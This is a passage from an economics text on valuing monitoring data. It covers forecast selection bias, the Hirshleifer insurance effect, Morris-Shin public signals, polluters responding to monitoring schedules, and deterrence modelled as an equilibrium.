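Economists tend to study programmes with large effects and good records, so the average published benefit is probably larger than the average programme's. Molina and Rudik's hurricane study shows how much selection can matter. Its first draft covered 18 of the 29 hurricanes from 2005 to 2020, chosen because they were especially strong or destructive, according to NBER's *The Value of Improving Hurricane Forecasts*. That draft put the gain from better forecasts at $5 billion per hurricane. When Molina and Rudik included every landfall and two more years, their estimate fell to $2 billion.

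Selection probably explains much of this drop. If the savings had been zero for the 11 missing hurricanes, the average over all 29 would have been about $3.1 billion. The savings were 19% in both the first draft and the 2026 revision, so a planner could more safely apply the percentage to a new storm than the dollar figure.

Results may not carry over to other places either. Before the programme, average PM2.5 in China was about five times the World Health Organization's guideline, and the matched comparison found no discernible effect on deaths in the cleanest weeks. A city with mostly clean air would probably benefit much less from the same monitors. DETER depended on police who could reach the clearings and a law that let them destroy equipment. A country without these would get little from the same alerts.

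The Chinese programme's benefit averages about RMB 67 million a year for each of its 1,400 stations, but this average is almost no help in estimating the value of an eleventh station in a city that already has ten.

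## When several parties respond to the data

In the Amazon, much of the forest survived because people who might have cleared it expected officers to arrive. Most value of information calculations leave out such responses. They assume a single decision maker and a state that measurement doesn't change. When other people also respond to the data, or to being measured, better data can leave some or even all of them worse off.

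### Why ignoring the data no longer helps

A lone decision maker can always ignore free data and get the same payoff as before. When several parties are involved, a party that ignores the data may not get its old payoff, because the others know the data exist.

*Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with two firms that make the same product. Suppose the price in euros is 120 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. If the firms choose their output at the same time, each makes 40 units and earns €1,600. If the second firm instead sees the first firm's output before choosing its own, the first makes 60 units, knowing that the second will then do best by making 30. The price falls to €30, and the second firm earns only €900. Going back to 40 units would reduce its profit further, to €800.

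The second firm has lost €700 by gaining information, while the first has gained €200. Buyers gain €850 from the lower price, so society is €350 better off. Bertschinger and colleagues also proved that in almost any game, some small change in information makes a player better informed but worse off, unless the analyst restricts which changes are possible.

### The Hirshleifer effect

Information can also harm everyone by arriving too early. Hirshleifer (1971) showed in *The Private and Social Value of Information* that people who dislike risk may prefer not to learn who will suffer a loss until they have traded that risk away.

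Suppose each of 1,000 households has €100,000, and a flood next year will cost 100 of them €64,000 each. Nobody knows which 100, and nobody can prevent the damage. A household's utility is the square root of its wealth in thousands of euros. Insurance sold at cost is €6,400 per household, so every household buys it and is certain to have €93,600.

Now suppose a perfect forecast identifies the 100 households that will be flooded before anyone has bought insurance. The other 900 no longer want it, and no insurer will cover a certain loss for less than €64,000. Before the forecast is released, each household therefore has a 90 per cent chance of keeping €100,000 and a 10 per cent chance of being left with €36,000. Its average utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6, the same as from a guaranteed €92,160. The forecast therefore costs each household the equivalent of €1,440, even though the flood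 does the same damage. Before knowing who will be flooded, the 1,000 households would together pay up to €1.44 million to prevent the forecast from being released.

*Relational Communication* cites Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris's general explanation that more information can rule out agreements by adding conditions they must meet. The insurance only has to suit a household on average before the forecast, but afterwards it also has to suit households that know they are safe.

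The harm disappears if the households buy their insurance first, and any reduction in losses that the forecast allows is then a gain. Even if they don't, the forecast can still do more good than harm if people can act on it. In this example, it would be worth having if it let the 100 households reduce their losses by at least €9,500 each, or about 15 per cent.

Less precise information does less harm. Suppose a flood map shows only that half of the homes have a 20 per cent risk and the other half have none. Insurance for the risky homes then costs €12,800, and the map leaves each household worse off by the equivalent of €110, measured before anyone knows which half their home is in. Such a map would easily be worthwhile if it also stopped people building in flood-prone places. But an insurer's gain from charging risky homes more would mostly be a transfer from their owners.

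Insurers may not gain from private information either. *Freemium Model for Information Provision* (2026) presents a simple model in which an insurer will not pay for any information about a customer's risk, because its decision on whether to offer a policy shows the customer what it has learned.

### Private gains that are transfers

In Hirshleifer's numerical example, identical people will each have 200 units of corn next year if the harvest is good and 80 if it is bad. They can trade claims to good-harvest corn and bad-harvest corn. A person who secretly learns that the harvest will be good can sell their claim to bad-harvest corn before it becomes worthless and buy 133 more units of good-harvest corn. If everyone learns the same thing, prices adjust at once and each person still ends up with 200 units. Knowing the harvest early can therefore enrich one person, but it has no value to the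 community as a whole because it does not produce more corn.

Public information becomes socially valuable when people can change what they produce. In a second version of the example, everyone can invest a little corn to increase either the good harvest or the bad one. With a public forecast, people invest in the harvest that will occur. A secret forecast does not have this effect, because prices have not changed and the informed person still makes more by investing in the harvest that will not occur and selling the worthless claim to it.

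The same distinction applies to satellite estimates of crops. Suppose a trader learns of a drought two weeks before the official harvest report and buys 100,000 tonnes of grain at €200 a tonne. The price then rises to €230, and the trader makes €3 million. The farmers who sold early lose the same amount. If the early purchases also lead exporters to save 10,000 tonnes for when grain is scarcer and worth €30 a tonne more, society gains €300,000. An analyst who valued the satellite data at the trader's willingness to pay would overstate its value to society tenfold.

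Financial support from users can therefore be poor evidence of social value. Hirshleifer gives the example of a horse race that costs $100 to run and produces $5 worth of knowledge about breeding. Several owners would gladly share the cost if each were convinced that their own horse was the fastest and expected to win $90 in bets.

### Leaning too heavily on a public signal

Public data can also do harm when people want to match each other's decisions. In *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris and Shin (2002) modelled people who each receive a private signal about the state and also see a public one. Each wants to choose an action close to both the true state and what the others choose. House buyers in a coastal town similarly care about both the true flood risk and what future buyers of their homes will think of it.

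Let *r* be the weight each person gives to matching the others, and let *k* be the precision of the public signal divided by that of a private one, where precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error. In equilibrium, the weight each person puts on the public signal is:

*k* / (*k* + 1 − *r*)

Someone who cared only about the truth would give the public signal a weight of *k*/(*k* + 1). The extra weight is rational for each person, because the public signal also helps predict what the others will do. But everyone then makes the same mistake when the public signal is wrong. The table shows the average squared error for *r* = 0.75, relative to having no public signal.

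| Precision of public signal (*k*) | Weight on it in equilibrium | Error in equilibrium | Weight for accuracy alone | Error with that weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 33% | 1.33 | 11% | 0.89 |
| 1/2 | 67% | 1.00 | 33% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.68 | 50% | 0.50 |

A poor public signal raises the average error by a third, but it would reduce the error if people used it only to estimate the state.

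Many readers took this as an argument against openness by central banks. Svensson (2006), in a comment also called *Social Value of Public Information*, showed that the model mostly supports openness. Making the public signal more precise does harm only if *k* is below (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*). This requires people to care more about matching each other than about the truth, and the public signal to be less than an eighth as precise as each person's private one. Morris, Shin and Tong accepted these conclusions in their reply, but added that when *r* is close to 1, a public signal has to be almost as precise as a private one to be better than no public signal, and that public and private signals may share errors.

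Under Svensson's conditions, this problem is unlikely for most public monitoring, because a national agency usually knows more about a river or a storm than any one resident does. A coarse flood map might be an exception in a town where property owners know which streets flood.

People sometimes want to differ from each other instead, as fishing crews do when they avoid crowded waters. Morris and Shin found that people in this situation rely too heavily on their private signals.

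Public data can also replace information that people would have gathered themselves. *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition* (2022) presents a model in which people gather less precise private information when public information improves. If a water company switches off its own gauges because the government has installed one, the analyst should count the company's savings but subtract the value of the information lost.

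### When the monitored change what they do

Pollution, unlike a storm, can fall because it is being monitored. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) measured this effect in the United States, where many air monitors ran only every sixth day. It used satellite observations of airborne particles on all six days at 1,193 such sites between 2001 and 2013.

Pollution was 1.6 per cent higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones. The gap exceeded 7 per cent when the previous month's pollution was above the level of the annual legal standard, and almost disappeared when the air had recently been clean. Zou found no gap at sites that measured every day, or at sites that mostly used the six-day schedule but measured pollutants with no legal limit. Weather or traffic would have affected those sites too, so a response to the regulation is the most likely explanation. At sites that measured every third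 day, the gap was below 0.3 per cent and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

A later report by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) Office of Inspector General, *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), found larger gaps. Fine-particle pollution was about 9 per cent higher on days when monitors were offline at sites that measured every third day, and about 4 per cent higher at daily sites. Daily sites have no scheduled days off, so part of their gap could come from events that both pollute the air and stop the monitor, such as fires. The report did not find malicious behaviour at any site. But of the sites with worse air when offline, 18 per cent would have gone from meeting the standards to breaching them if the gap had been counted. The EPA agreed to screen sites regularly against other measurements.

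In China, the response was to under-report pollution. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reported pollution just before and just after each city's monitoring became automatic. Reported levels of PM10, which includes coarser particles than PM2.5, immediately rose by 35 per cent and stayed higher. According to the American Economic Association, the estimated change was an increase in more than 70 per cent of the cities, so the problem was widespread.

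Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the result and found that it held with different weather data. They found no meaningful jump in pollution measured by satellite, which supports the view that the reports changed without a change in air quality.

### Likelihoods that stop holding

An analyst usually estimates an instrument's error rates from past data, collected when less may have depended on the readings. If a reading now decides whether a polluter faces new costs, those error rates may no longer apply.

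The 95 per cent test on the Weser rates 5 per cent of bad rivers "good" and is worth €3.6 million a year. If polluters respond to the test and that share rises to 10 per cent, a manager who still trusts the test will lose 99 × 0.10 − 9 × 0.95 = €1.35 million a year. The test loses all its value once the share reaches 8.6 per cent.

More readings reduce random error but not this kind of bias. Suppose a county samples its air every sixth day and measures an average of 14.5 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre, when the limit is 15. If pollution is 1.6 per cent higher on the other five days, the true average is 14.7 and the county still complies. If it is 7 per cent higher, the true average is 15.3, and another twenty years of readings on the same schedule would not reveal the breach.

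Measuring every day would leave polluters no unmonitored days on which to emit more. Zou cites a 1993 estimate that daily measurement cost about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for measurement every sixth day. An analysis that valued the extra readings only for reducing random error would miss their main advantage.

### Deterrence without a single fine

Suppose a factory saves €50,000 a year by not treating its waste, which causes €200,000 of harm downstream. A monitor would detect the pollution with some probability, and the regulator would then fine the factory €100,000. The factory treats its waste if the expected fine is more than €50,000.

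| Chance of detection | Factory's choice | Expected fines | Social gain from the monitor, before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Pollute | €20,000 | €0 |
| 40% | Pollute | €40,000 | €0 |
| 60% | Treat the waste | €0 | €150,000 |
| 90% | Treat the waste | €0 | €150,000 |

At 60 per cent, every reading is clean and the regulator never acts. An analyst who looks only for readings that changed an official decision will find none and value the monitor at zero. If the regulator then closes it, the factory will start polluting. The monitor's social gain is the €200,000 of harm avoided minus the €50,000 cost of treatment. Fines are transfers and do not add to this gain, so an analyst who judged the monitors only by fine revenue would wrongly prefer the 40 per cent monitor to the 60 per cent one.

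This is consistent with the rule that data have no value if no possible reading would change a decision. The factory complies because it believes that a bad reading would lead to a fine. The monitor deters nobody if the regulator has no power or will to act and neighbours and customers would not respond either.

Zou's results include a small example of deterrence. When a monitor closed, pollution rose on its former monitoring days but did not fall on other days, so the monitor had reduced pollution and not just shifted it. Pollution at these sites had been about 2.1 per cent lower on monitoring days, but these were only one day in six, so average pollution was only about 0.35 per cent lower. The response to monitoring made the readings misleading but also made the air slightly cleaner, and a valuation should count both effects.

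Deterrence in the Amazon was much stronger, and it does not seem to have hurt farming much. *Command and Control*, an early version of the Brazilian study by Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, found that stricter monitoring had no effect on local agricultural production.

### Modelling the responses

An analyst can include these effects by first listing everyone who will see the data or know that someone is collecting them, what each could do, and what each wants. The analyst then looks for an *equilibrium* with the monitoring and another without it. In an equilibrium, each party's action is the best response to the others' actions. The value to society is the difference in total payoffs between the two equilibria, where payments from one party to another cancel out.

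Some situations have several equilibria. For instance, after a worrying flood map, everyone in a district might stay because their neighbours are staying, or everyone might leave. Bertschinger and colleagues point out that there is then no single correct pair of cases to compare, so the analyst should report a range.

A simpler check is often enough. The analyst can calculate how much the error rates would have to change to alter the best action, as with the 8.6 per cent on the Weser, and ask whether the people being monitored could plausibly cause a change that large. Independent measurements, such as Zou's satellite data, can show whether they already have.

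A single-decision-maker analysis is good enough when nobody can influence the state or the readings, one user's action barely affects the others' payoffs, and the data do not undo insurance or similar agreements. A dam operator's river gauge and moorings that measure an ocean current usually meet these conditions. Frost warnings nearly meet them, but if the warnings save enough of the crop to lower its price, some of the growers' gain passes to consumers. The analysis is least reliable for monitors used to enforce a pollution limit, surveys that guide competing fishing fleets, and crop estimates sold to traders.
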